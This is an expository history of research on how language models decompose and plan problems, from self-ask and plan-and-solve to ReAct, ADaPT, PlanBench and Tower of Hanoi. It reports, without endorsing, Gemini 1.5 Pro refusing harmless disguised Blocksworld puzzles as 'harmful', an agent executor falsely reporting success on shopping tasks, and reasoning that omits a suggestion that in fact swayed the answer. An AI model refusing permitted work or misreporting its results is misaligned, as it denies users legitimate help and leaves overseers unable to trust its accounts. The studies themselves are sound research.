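Least-to-most prompting usually sets the whole list of sub-problems before solving any of them. Other methods from 2022 let the model choose each sub-problem after seeing the answer to the previous one.

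One motive was a weakness that Press and colleagues described in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). A model may correctly answer that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that Boyne was born in 1971, yet fail when asked directly for the birth year of the book's author. The compositionality gap is how often a model gets such a two-step question wrong when it answers both steps correctly. Press and colleagues found this gap consistently across the GPT-3 family. They proposed self-ask, in which the model writes a follow-up question and answers it before continuing, so that the author's name is already in the text when the model generates the year. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (2023) lists self-ask among the methods that improved on plain step-by-step reasoning by answering one sub-question at a time.

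The gap persisted after GPT-3. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured it on four tasks, including one about authors' birth years. For Meta's Llama 3 models, it fell from 72% at one billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, though the instruction-tuned 405-billion model did no better than the 70-billion one. The gap was smaller for reasoning models, at 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% compared with 41% for the corresponding pair from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The ordinary models had to answer immediately, while the reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens first, so some of the improvement may come from having room to write down the intermediate fact. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models still failed up to 18% of two-step questions after answering both parts correctly.

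Dua, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions*, developed a similar method for DROP. To find who kicked the longest field goal in the first half of a game, the model first writes a question about all the field goals in that half and answers it with 12, 42 and 33 yards. It then writes and answers a question about which is largest, and finally one about who kicked the 42-yard field goal. The model writes each question in one call and answers it in another, and each call has its own exemplars. The program can therefore retrieve new exemplars for each simple question, including some taken from complex questions very different from the current one.

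With GPT-J, a freely available six-billion-parameter model, successive prompting scored an F1 of 31.9 on DROP, compared with 27.6 for chain of thought. Nearly half of that difference came from a calculator that did the counting and comparing, without which successive prompting scored 29.9. The exemplars came from 300 questions that the researchers split by hand and a large set of synthetic questions that a program built from Wikipedia tables.

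Because asking and answering are separate roles, Dua and colleagues could also replace either one with a trained model and leave the other unchanged. Training the answerer on only the 300 hand-split questions raised F1 from 30.8 to 40.3, while training the asker on them raised it only to 31.4. The main weakness was in answering simple questions, as it was in Zhou and colleagues' errors on the same test.

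Splitting a question can also make it harder to answer. In one DROP paragraph, Korean immigrants left the port of Chemulpo in 1905, then took a train to Veracruz, where they boarded another boat. When asked which port they left first, a trained version of the system looked up the year for each port, got 1905 both times, and answered Veracruz. The text makes the order obvious, but asking separately for each date leaves it out. Dua and colleagues note that the right size for a sub-question depends on what the model can already answer, so a decomposition that helps one model may be unnecessary for another. Each extra question also requires another call to the model.

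### A library of prompts

Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, took the separation of roles further. Their planner, called the decomposer, writes a short program in which each line names a handler to carry it out. A handler can be another prompt with its own exemplars, a further decomposition, or ordinary software such as a search engine. The planner can call a handler without a description of how it works, just as a programmer can call a library function without reading its code.

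Khot and colleagues tried this on a harder version of the last-letter task, in which the model must join, say, the fourth letter of every word. A handler called "split" separates the text into words, another finds the letter at a given position in each word, and a third joins the letters. The model often failed to find a letter by its position, so they broke that step down further. The same "split" handler lists the letters of a word with their positions, and a new handler picks one from the list.

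With exemplars of three words, decomposed prompting kept close to 100% accuracy on lists of four and five words, while chain of thought and least-to-most prompting did worse. Chain of thought still did worse when Khot and colleagues put the entire procedure, down to numbering the letters, in a single prompt. Giving each call only one small task, with exemplars for that task alone, seems to have helped.

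A handler can also call the planner again. To reverse a long list, the planner splits it in half, has each half reversed in the same way, and joins the results in the opposite order. The splitting continues until the pieces are short enough for the model to reverse reliably. An older model handled lists longer than those in its exemplars much better with this method than with ordinary chain of thought, which failed to generalise to them at all.

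Decomposed prompting is the closest of the prompting methods here to options in reinforcement learning. "Split" is a reusable routine with a defined job, and the planner calls it in more than one place. But Khot and colleagues wrote the routine and chose where it applied, and it exists as a text file outside the model. The complete system passes the test of reuse, but that is little evidence that the model alone would.

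One of their smaller experiments shows that decomposition can raise scores without improving the reasoning. On GSM8K, they added a separate prompt after an ordinary chain of thought to extract the answer from the finished solution. Accuracy rose from 36% to 50.6% because the usual scoring script searches for the words "answer is", and many correct solutions ended in some other way. Zhou and colleagues' single-exemplar prompt for GSM8K also requested the final answer separately, so some of its 1.5-point advantage could have the same cause.

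### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

These accuracy figures don't show whether a model uses the sub-questions it writes. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), using a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. They call reasoning faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. They compared chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes sub-questions and their answers in one continuous text. In factored decomposition, the model answers each sub-question in a separate call, without seeing the original question, and a final call combines the answers.

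They then had the model insert a mistake into one step, write the rest of the reasoning, and answer the question again. If the answer stayed the same, it probably didn't depend much on the written steps. In another test, the user's message suggested a wrong answer, and the researchers measured how far accuracy fell. The model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning, so any fall shows an influence that the written steps leave out.

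| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points of accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

When a mistake was inserted, the model changed its answer about three times as often with either form of decomposition as with chain of thought. Factored decomposition was best at resisting the wrong suggestion, as one would expect, since the calls that answer sub-questions never see it. Chain-of-thought decomposition did worse than plain chain of thought, so the question-and-answer format alone gave no protection. Keeping the calls separate did protect against the suggestion, but it lowered accuracy by about four points. Sometimes the model wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original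 question, and repeated them when it got no useful answer.

The inserted mistakes are good evidence that the final answer depends on the written text, but weaker evidence that it depends on the plan. Each step paired a sub-question with its answer, so many of the mistakes would have been false facts, such as a wrong date for when a band formed. A model that used those facts would change its answer even if it ignored the plan. Similarly, Perez and colleagues had found that their trained system did just as well when it saw the answers without the sub-questions. Swapping one valid plan for another would separate the two explanations, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues didn't try it.

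## Plan-and-solve prompting, 2023

The prompting methods of 2022 mostly needed new exemplars for each kind of problem. A year after least-to-most prompting, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, tried to remove the need for exemplars by telling the model to make a plan and carry it out. If this works, the model must have acquired some ability to decompose problems in training, because the prompt doesn't show it how.

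### An instruction in place of exemplars

Kojima, Gu and colleagues introduced the baseline, zero-shot chain of thought, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). The method calls the model twice. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model writes out its reasoning. The second prompt adds an unfinished sentence to all of that text, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model completes it. With text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Chain of thought with eight exemplars scored 48.7%, so the zero-shot method achieved most of the same gain without exemplars.

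Plan-and-solve prompting, or PS, keeps the two calls but changes the instruction in the first. The new instruction begins "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem," followed by a direction to carry out the plan step by step. A longer version, PS+, adds instructions to "extract relevant variables and their corresponding numerals" before planning, to calculate intermediate results, and to pay attention to arithmetic and common sense. Wang and colleagues added the instruction about variables because they suspected that a model that overlooks a number will also skip the step that needs it.

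One of their problems concerns a dance class of 20 students. Of these, 20% take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. What percentage take hip-hop? Told to think step by step, a model can start calculating immediately. It finds that four students take contemporary dance, and if it then forgets to work out how many remain, it may take 25% of the whole class, get five jazz students and answer 55%. Under PS+, text-davinci-003 listed the three given numbers, wrote the whole plan, and only then did the arithmetic:

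| Plan | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 1. Students in contemporary dance | 20% of 20 = 4 |
| 2. Students remaining | 20 − 4 = 16 |
| 3. Students in jazz | 25% of 16 = 4 |
| 4. Students in hip-hop | 16 − 4 = 12 |
| 5. Percentage in hip-hop | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% |

A hasty solution leaves out the second step, but once the step is in the plan, the model is likely to write a line for it.

### Results with GPT-3

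Wang and colleagues compared the prompts on six sets of arithmetic problems, using text-davinci-003, the successor to the model Kojima and colleagues used. The last column shows scores for chain-of-thought prompting with four or eight exemplars, depending on the set. All scores are percentages.

| Set | Problems | Step by step | PS | PS+ | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 600 | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 93.6 |
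| GSM8K | 1,319 | 56.4 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 58.4 |
| AddSub | 395 | 85.3 | 88.1 | 92.2 | 91.6 |
| AQuA | 254 | 38.9 | 42.5 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| SingleEq | 508 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 94.7 | 93.5 |
| SVAMP | 1,000 | 69.9 | 72.0 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| Average | | 70.4 | 72.9 | 76.7 | 77.6 |

PS+ nearly matched prompting with exemplars on average. Despite the method's name, the instruction to plan added only 2.5 points, while the additional instructions added another 3.8.

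On GSM8K, planning gained 1.8 points, which is too little to mean much. A score of about 57% on 1,319 problems has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{1319}} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends 2.7 points either way. Both prompts faced the same problems, which allows a finer comparison. PS solved about 24 more than the baseline. By the usual 5% standard, that is statistically significant only if fewer than about 150 problems changed between right and wrong, for instance with 87 gained and 63 lost. Wang and colleagues don't report how many changed. With a model that fails over 40% of the problems, a new prompt could easily change more than that.

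The six arithmetic datasets together are better evidence, because plan-and-solve (PS) prompting beat the baseline on every one. It solved about 91 more of the 4,076 problems, a gain of 2.2 percentage points that would rarely occur by chance. So telling this model to plan probably helped a little with arithmetic.

Wang and colleagues also tested the other instructions without the plan. When told to extract the variables and then solve the problem step by step, the model scored 50.5% on GSM8K, 5.9 points below the baseline. Adding an instruction to calculate intermediate results raised the score to 54.8%. The full PS+ prompt, which includes a plan, scored 59.3%. Extracting the variables seems to help only when the model also plans how to use them, though PS+ beat the plain instruction to plan by only 1.1 points here, or about 15 problems.

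### How much depended on the wording

Wang and colleagues tried several wordings of the PS+ prompt on most datasets and used the best one for each dataset in their main comparison. On AQuA, four wordings scored 42.5%, 42.9%, 43.7% and 46.0%, and the main comparison reports 46.0%. They scored the wordings on the same problems they used for that comparison, and mention no separate problems for choosing between them. The PS+ scores are therefore somewhat inflated, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to owe something to luck.

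Some of the differences between wordings look like noise. One rewording changed "devise a plan" to "devise a complete plan" and "numeral calculation" to "numerical calculation". It raised the score on MultiArith from 88.3% to 91.8% and lowered it on AddSub from 92.2% to 87.8%. There is no obvious reason why asking for a complete plan would help with one set of simple word problems and hurt with another. Nearly the same wording used on all six sets averaged 75.4%, compared with 76.7% for the selected wordings. The 75.4% average is still five points above the baseline, so selection explains only a small part of the gain.

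It matters much more outside arithmetic. In the Coin Flip task, a coin starts heads up, several people either flip it or don't, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. The model got 96.8% right with zero-shot chain of thought. With two general instructions to make a plan, it scored 70.6% and 72.6%. The score reached 99.6% only when Wang and colleagues told the model to work out at every step whether the person flips the coin and which side is now up. In that prompt they had written the decomposition themselves, much as Zhou and colleagues had done in their exemplars.

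CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, such as where one might find a bench among trees. The best prompt on it was written for arithmetic and told the model to extract variables and numerals. This prompt scored 71.9%, compared with 67.4% for a simple instruction to plan and 65.2% for an instruction to think step by step. In the two sample answers that Wang and colleagues print, the model listed no variables and wrote no plan, so the prompt probably improved something other than planning.

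### What a plan can repair

To see which mistakes the prompts prevented, Wang and colleagues sorted the wrong answers to 100 GSM8K problems into three types.

| | Step by step | PS | PS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation errors | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Missing steps | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Misunderstandings | 27 | 26 | 27 |
| All wrong answers | 46 | 43 | 39 |

These numbers are small, but they fit how the method works. Listing the steps before doing the arithmetic can keep the model from leaving one out, but it can't do much about a misread problem, because the model writes the plan from the same misreading.

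*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) describes a mistake that a later model, GPT-4o, made on a word problem. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She has invited 16 people, and bags cost $2 each, so she needs 12 bags, for $24. The model reduced the 16 guests to 12, then multiplied by 0.75 again and got nine bags, for $18. It would have made the same mistake with a plan to find how many guests will come, then the number of bags, then the cost.

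A weak model can do much better when it is given a better plan than its own. Qiu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had GPT-4 write plans for GSM8K problems, without the calculations, and gave them to weaker models. GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 77.3% to 89.2%, and Llama2-7b, a small open model from Meta, from 26.8% to 52.4%. Qiu and colleagues estimated from Llama2-7b's accuracy on single calculations that it would score 58.3% if it always chose the right steps, so GPT-4's plans closed most of the gap. These plans also contained GPT-4's understanding of the problem, which a weak model's own plan lacks. Zhou and colleagues had seen much the same effect when they wrote decompositions by hand.

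A plan helps only if the model follows it, and in one of Wang and colleagues' printed examples it didn't. The problem asks how many apples are left over when a cafeteria orders 42 red apples and 7 green ones and nine students want fruit. The model planned to subtract the number of apples from the number of students, which would give −40, but then calculated 49 − 9 = 40, the right answer. It seems to have worked from the problem rather than the plan. Wang and colleagues found a plan in 90 of 100 sampled outputs and took this as a sign that strong planning abilities were emerging in recent models. But the prompt had asked for a plan, so the count mainly shows that the model followed instructions.

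### Searching over partial plans

A model using plan-and-solve prompting writes a single plan and follows it. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), from the same month, instead used a program to explore several partial solutions and drop the unpromising ones. One test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

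Each solution takes three steps, and each step replaces two numbers with one. The search works as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes several possible next steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. GPT-4 rates each result three times for whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".
3. The program keeps the five results with the best ratings and repeats the process from each of them.

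On 100 fairly hard games, ordinary chain of thought solved 4%. The search solved 74%, or 45% when it kept only one result at each step. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts began with a step that made a solution impossible. Even with 100 chain-of-thought attempts per game, at least one was right in only 49% of games.

The search takes a lot of computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates roughly 280 model calls per game, four for each of about 70 partial solutions. The search also requires a problem whose partial solutions are easy to judge. Yao and colleagues decided what counted as a step and wrote the prompts for proposing and rating, and their program did the searching. GPT-4's guesses and ratings were good enough for the search to work, but nothing in the method would lead the model to search by itself.

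### Planning instructions and newer models

The gains from these prompts shrank as models changed. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) retested "Let's think step by step" on later models. With all the models combined, the largest improvement on any benchmark was 2.78 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The newest of these models mostly wrote out their reasoning without the prompt.

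The most thorough retest of plan-and-solve is by Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*. They tested eight prompting techniques on twelve models, using ten sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to industrial sensors, and extracted the answers by the same rules throughout. Eight of the models did no separate reasoning before answering. The other four were open reasoning models, two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The figures are average accuracy in percent.

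| Prompt | Eight ordinary models | Four reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 48.27 | 70.84 |
| Think step by step | 52.68 | 70.69 |
| Plan and solve | 52.88 | 70.32 |

For the ordinary models, planning scored 4.61 points higher than answering directly but only 0.2 points higher than thinking step by step, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling the model to think step by step "as a reliability engineer" did about as well. Preet and colleagues conclude that these prompts probably all work by getting the model to write some reasoning before it answers. Repeating the question several times, which makes the prompt longer without calling for reasoning, didn't help.

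For the reasoning models, the instruction to plan made no significant difference. Preet and colleagues didn't try it on closed reasoning models such as GPT-5, and multiple-choice questions may need less planning than other work. But Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Focused Chain-of-Thought*, found much the same on math problems that aren't multiple choice. They gave four Qwen3 reasoning models either an ordinary step-by-step prompt or the same prompt with the PS+ instructions added. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the largest model solved 99.0% either way, counting a problem as solved if any of five attempts was right. That leaves almost no room for improvement. GSM-Hard, which puts unusual numbers into GSM8K problems, leaves more:

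| Qwen3 model | Solved, step by step | Solved, with PS+ | Tokens, step by step | Tokens, with PS+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 65.88% | 65.43% | 5,235 | 4,989 |
| 4 billion | 70.36% | 71.49% | 5,674 | 5,318 |
| 14 billion | 71.87% | 72.86% | 4,429 | 4,285 |
| 32 billion | 70.13% | 70.96% | 4,516 | 4,238 |

The three larger models scored about a point higher with the planning instructions, and all four wrote slightly less. Struppek and colleagues consider neither difference noticeable.

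Changing how the models read the problems did help on GSM-Hard. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day and she bakes muffins with 4,933,828 of them. The 14-billion-parameter model treated the larger number as a typo and generated thousands of tokens guessing at the real one. Struppek and colleagues had another model, GPT-5 mini, reduce each problem to a numbered list of facts, and told the Qwen3 models to use only those facts. The largest model's score rose to 77.03%, with less than half as many tokens. Like GPT-3 in 2023, the model had trouble understanding the problem, which a plan doesn't fix.

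An instruction to plan may add so little partly because models now plan anyway. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) finds planning in 87–91% of reasoning models' responses on MATH-500 and a broad multiple-choice test, and almost as often in responses from comparable models without reasoning training. The training made a much larger difference to self-correction, which appeared in roughly 21–55% of responses with it and 3–15% without it. This is weak evidence of a lasting abstraction, since the counts rely on another model's labels, and a response can contain a plan that doesn't affect the solution.

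More explicit steps can also make reasoning look better without improving the result. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested how well models plan experiments to tell competing explanations apart. When given explicit four-step instructions, all nine models wrote predictions that received higher marks. The change in how often they identified the right explanation ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero.

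## Plans carried out step by step, and tests of planning ability, 2022–2026

A model can write out every step of a math solution even if its plan is wrong, but a step that is an action can fail when it is carried out. "Take the mug from the cabinet" works only if there is a mug in the cabinet, and the planner doesn't know whether there is one until the door is open. If the step fails, the planner needs a way to detect the failure and change the steps that follow.

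A common test is ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. The game describes a room, accepts commands such as "open fridge 1" and reports what happens. A language model plays it as an agent, which means it acts in a loop, with each report added to its input before it writes the next command. One kind of task is to put a clean mug on a desk. Some tasks involve more than 50 locations and take more than 50 commands.

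### Acting and reasoning in turn

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lets the model write thoughts between its commands. The agent chooses from $A \cup L$, where $A$ is the set of commands the game accepts and $L$ is the set of all possible text. A thought is a choice from $L$ that changes nothing in the household but stays in the input, so it affects later choices.

Human-written examples show the model when to think. In one example, the task is to put clean lettuce on a dining table. The model's first thought splits the task into finding the lettuce, cleaning it and putting it on the table. Its second thought lists likely places to look, starting with the fridge. The lettuce isn't in the fridge, so the agent tries the dining table next and finds it there. In a similar task with a mug, the agent also issues one command at a time, so it has no fixed plan to abandon when a cabinet is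 empty.

Yao and colleagues tested this on 134 games with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from Google. ReAct completed 71% of the games with the best of six sets of examples, and 57% on average across the six. When the thoughts were removed from the examples, PaLM completed 45% at best. An earlier system, trained on 100,000 expert games for each type of task, completed 37%.

Whether the plan made the difference is less clear. In another version of the prompt, the thoughts only repeated the current sub-goal before each action, and the best score fell to 53%. Yao and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of high-level decomposition and of common sense about where things are kept. But their printed example for cleaning tasks opens with the same three-part plan in both versions. The lower-scoring version leaves out the list of likely places, which may have mattered more than the plan.

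*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance to how closely the exemplars resemble the tasks. Small changes to the exemplars, such as using synonyms, hurt performance. Neither the alternation of thought and action nor the content of the thoughts explained the results.

Feedback seems to keep an agent from inventing facts. On HotpotQA, ReAct could search Wikipedia and answered 27.4% of questions correctly, slightly fewer than the 29.4% for chain of thought. Yao and colleagues examined samples of both methods' failures and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. However, 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% for chain of thought, and ReAct often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

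### Splitting a task only when the executor fails

In a plan-then-execute agent, the planner writes all the steps before the executor starts, as in plan-and-solve prompting. If the task is to put a clean mug on a desk, the planner might list three steps: find and take a mug, clean it, and put it on the desk. Each step gives the executor a smaller job with a shorter history, but if the executor can't find a mug, the whole task fails.

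Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, combined the two approaches. Their executor is a ReAct agent, and a controlling program calls the planner only after the executor has failed. The mug task then goes as follows:

1. The executor attempts the whole task and reports "task failed".
2. The planner splits the task into "find and take a mug" AND "clean it" AND "put it on the desk".
3. The executor attempts the first step and fails again, so the planner splits that step into looking on the countertop OR in the cabinet OR in a drawer.
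4. The executor tries these places in order until it has a mug. It then cleans the mug and puts it on the desk, with no further splitting.

AND means that every step must succeed, while OR means that one success is enough. The program applies the same procedure to each sub-task, down to a maximum depth, which was three levels for ALFWorld. ADaPT doesn't have to predict how difficult a step will be, which can be hard to know in advance because the mug may be in the first place the agent looks or in the last.

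Prasad and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare the methods on ALFWorld, the online shopping simulation WebShop, and TextCraft, their own game of crafting items from recipes that require other crafted items. They also tested Reflexion, which retries the whole task after writing notes on what went wrong. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
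| ReAct | 43.3 | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| Plan, then execute | 43.3 | 17.0 | 27.0 |
| Reflexion | 57.5 | 35.0 | 32.0 |
| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44.0 | 52.0 |

A fixed plan was no better than no plan on ALFWorld and much worse on WebShop. ADaPT's lead over Reflexion on WebShop was nine of 100 tasks in a single run, so it may be partly luck, but the other two differences are large. Extra computation doesn't explain them, because ADaPT made about as many model calls as Reflexion.

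ADaPT's advantage was greatest on tasks that needed more than one level of planning. On TextCraft recipes with two levels of ingredients, it succeeded 78.2% of the time, compared with 26.9% for ReAct. With three levels, the rates were 38.7% for ADaPT and 1.8% for ReAct, and ADaPT's successful runs split the task into more levels.

ReAct's 43.3% is well below the 71% that Yao and colleagues reported, partly because Prasad and colleagues used one prompt for all types of household task. With separate examples for each type, ReAct rose to 56.7% and ADaPT to 79.8%. When the executor's prompt demonstrated only basic skills such as taking or heating an object, the executor alone completed 3.3% of a smaller set of games, and ADaPT completed 41.7%. Splitting tasks can evidently compensate for much of what the prompt doesn't demonstrate.

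The model worked out which places to search in an unfamiliar house, which is more than Khot and colleagues required of it with their fixed library of prompts. But Prasad and colleagues chose the basic skills, gave the planner six demonstrations of how to split up household tasks, and wrote the rule that calls the planner after a failure. They didn't train the model to do any of this, whereas researchers later trained agents to set their own sub-goals.

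### Blocksworld and its disguise

A high score on a household game may not show planning ability, since a model may know from its training text that people keep lettuce in fridges and wash it in sinks. To separate planning from this kind of knowledge, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) built *PlanBench* from problems in classical planning, the field that includes the planners described at the start of this history. In these problems, a formal description lists the possible actions, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes, so a program can check any plan by simulating it.

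Their main test was Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. It can pick a block up from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it, but it can't move a block that has another on top. In one problem, a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one. The goal is to put the orange block on the red one. GPT-4 moved the yellow block to the table, then the red block, and then put the orange block on the red one. The plan works, although moving the red block was unnecessary.

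GPT-4 solved 34.3% of 600 such problems, each with three to five blocks, after seeing one example. Some of the easier tests are more revealing. In one, the prompt contained a solved problem, and GPT-4 got 76.8% right when asked to solve the same problem with its goals listed in a different order. In another, the same repeated routine could solve both the example and the new problem, and GPT-4 got 28.2% right. This result is poor evidence that GPT-4 had a reusable abstraction.

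PlanBench also includes disguised versions, which replace the names of actions, objects and relations with misleading words or random strings. The rules are still in the prompt and the problems are logically identical, so a classical planner does equally well on both. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that, as of September 2024, the best ordinary model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but no ordinary model reached 5% on the disguised ones. Supplying a translation back into the plain terms raised GPT-4's score only to 10%. The misleading words clearly affected Gemini 1.5 Pro, which refused to answer the disguised problems on the grounds that doing so would be harmful.

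OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, had come out a week earlier, and it changed the picture.

| Blocksworld problems | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|
| Plain, 3–5 blocks | 97.8% |
| Disguised with misleading words | 52.8% |
| Disguised with random strings | 37.3% |
| Plain, 6–20 blocks, needing 20–40 steps | 23.6% |

Valmeekam and colleagues called this a huge improvement but far from robust. When they made 100 of the problems impossible, o1-preview recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a complete but wrong plan for 54. The drop on disguised problems doesn't prove that the model wasn't planning, since people would presumably also find Blocksworld harder with nonsense names. The drop on larger problems is stronger evidence against a lasting abstraction, because only the number of blocks changes.

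### Teaching a procedure by example

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether worked examples can teach models a procedure for solving a very easy kind of Blocksworld problem. Every block starts on the table and the goal is one stack, so the solver only has to add the blocks in order from the bottom. The examples built stacks of two or three blocks, and the 261 test problems needed stacks of 3 to 20.

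Without examples, GPT-4 solved 3.8% of the problems. Examples that explained the stacking procedure raised this to 59.3%, but accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. GPT-4 solved only 6.9% when the examples instead gave a general explanation of how actions change the state, which would apply to any planning problem. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns close to the examples instead of learning the procedure.

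That conclusion looks slightly too strong given the results in their own table. They also wrote examples of a method that solves every Blocksworld problem by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required stacks. GPT-4 kept most of its gain with this general method, scoring 51.3%, and Claude 3 Opus did better with it (37.1%) than with the narrow one (24.5%). The failure on taller stacks is stronger evidence for their view.

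Small errors adding up over a long solution could explain that failure. To test this, Stechly and colleagues used nested arithmetic such as 3/(9−(5+1)), in which every intermediate result is a single digit. All five models they tried got all 118 possible single operations right. GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long expressions, so they argue that accumulating error can't be the cause. But a model that always gets 5+1 right on its own can still make mistakes when it has to find 5+1 in a long expression, work it out and copy the rest correctly.

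### Plan checkers outside the model

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. For Blocksworld, a program only has to follow the listed actions, confirm that each is allowed, and check whether the last one reaches the goal. Kambhampati's group therefore proposed LLM-Modulo systems, in which a model suggests a plan and an external checker tests it. If the plan fails, the model tries again, and the system returns only plans that pass.

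Valmeekam and colleagues report that such a system, using ordinary models, had solved 82% of a subset of their Blocksworld problems and 70% of problems about delivering packages by truck and plane. They argue that it could be cheaper and safer than a reasoning model, which doesn't guarantee that its plan works. For problems that already have a formal description, a classical planner is better still. One such planner, Fast Downward, solved all 600 Blocksworld problems in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds for each of the plain ones.

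The checker needs exact rules, which a task like shopping doesn't have. ADaPT relied on the executor's own report of success, and on WebShop those reports overstated the true success rate by more than 30 percentage points. When the executor wrongly reported success, the program stopped without calling the planner.

### Tower of Hanoi and compounding errors

The argument about long solutions became much better known in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Their most discussed test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

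It has a well-known decomposition. To move $n$ disks, move the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and move the $n-1$ disks on top of it. Moving $n-1$ disks is the same problem with one disk fewer. If $M(n)$ is the number of moves, then

$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The plan stays short while the work grows enormously.

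Even an accurate model is likely to make an error somewhere in a long enough sequence. As with the joins in the last-letter task, $n$ independent steps with accuracy $p$ all succeed with probability $p^n$. At 99.9% accuracy per step, 1,000 steps all succeed with probability $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$.

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | effectively 0 |
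| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models Tower of Hanoi puzzles of increasing size, along with three other puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all the five-disk puzzles, but its accuracy was close to zero from about eight disks. Other models' accuracy fell in much the same way. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

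They also tried putting the solution algorithm in the prompt, and the models failed at about the same point. This suggests that finding the plan wasn't the main difficulty. The models must have become less accurate as the list of moves grew longer, or stopped trying to write it out, because a constant error rate doesn't explain the failures. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would solve 97% of five-disk puzzles and still 77% of eight-disk ones.

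Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued for the second possibility. The reply, which Lawsen credits mostly to Claude Opus, quotes a model that breaks off its list with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen estimates about ten tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. The limit can't explain failures at eight disks, which need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, but claims that the models cut their answers short anyway.

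Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, instead of a list of the 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The models could therefore state the decomposition, but they may have remembered it, since Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses.

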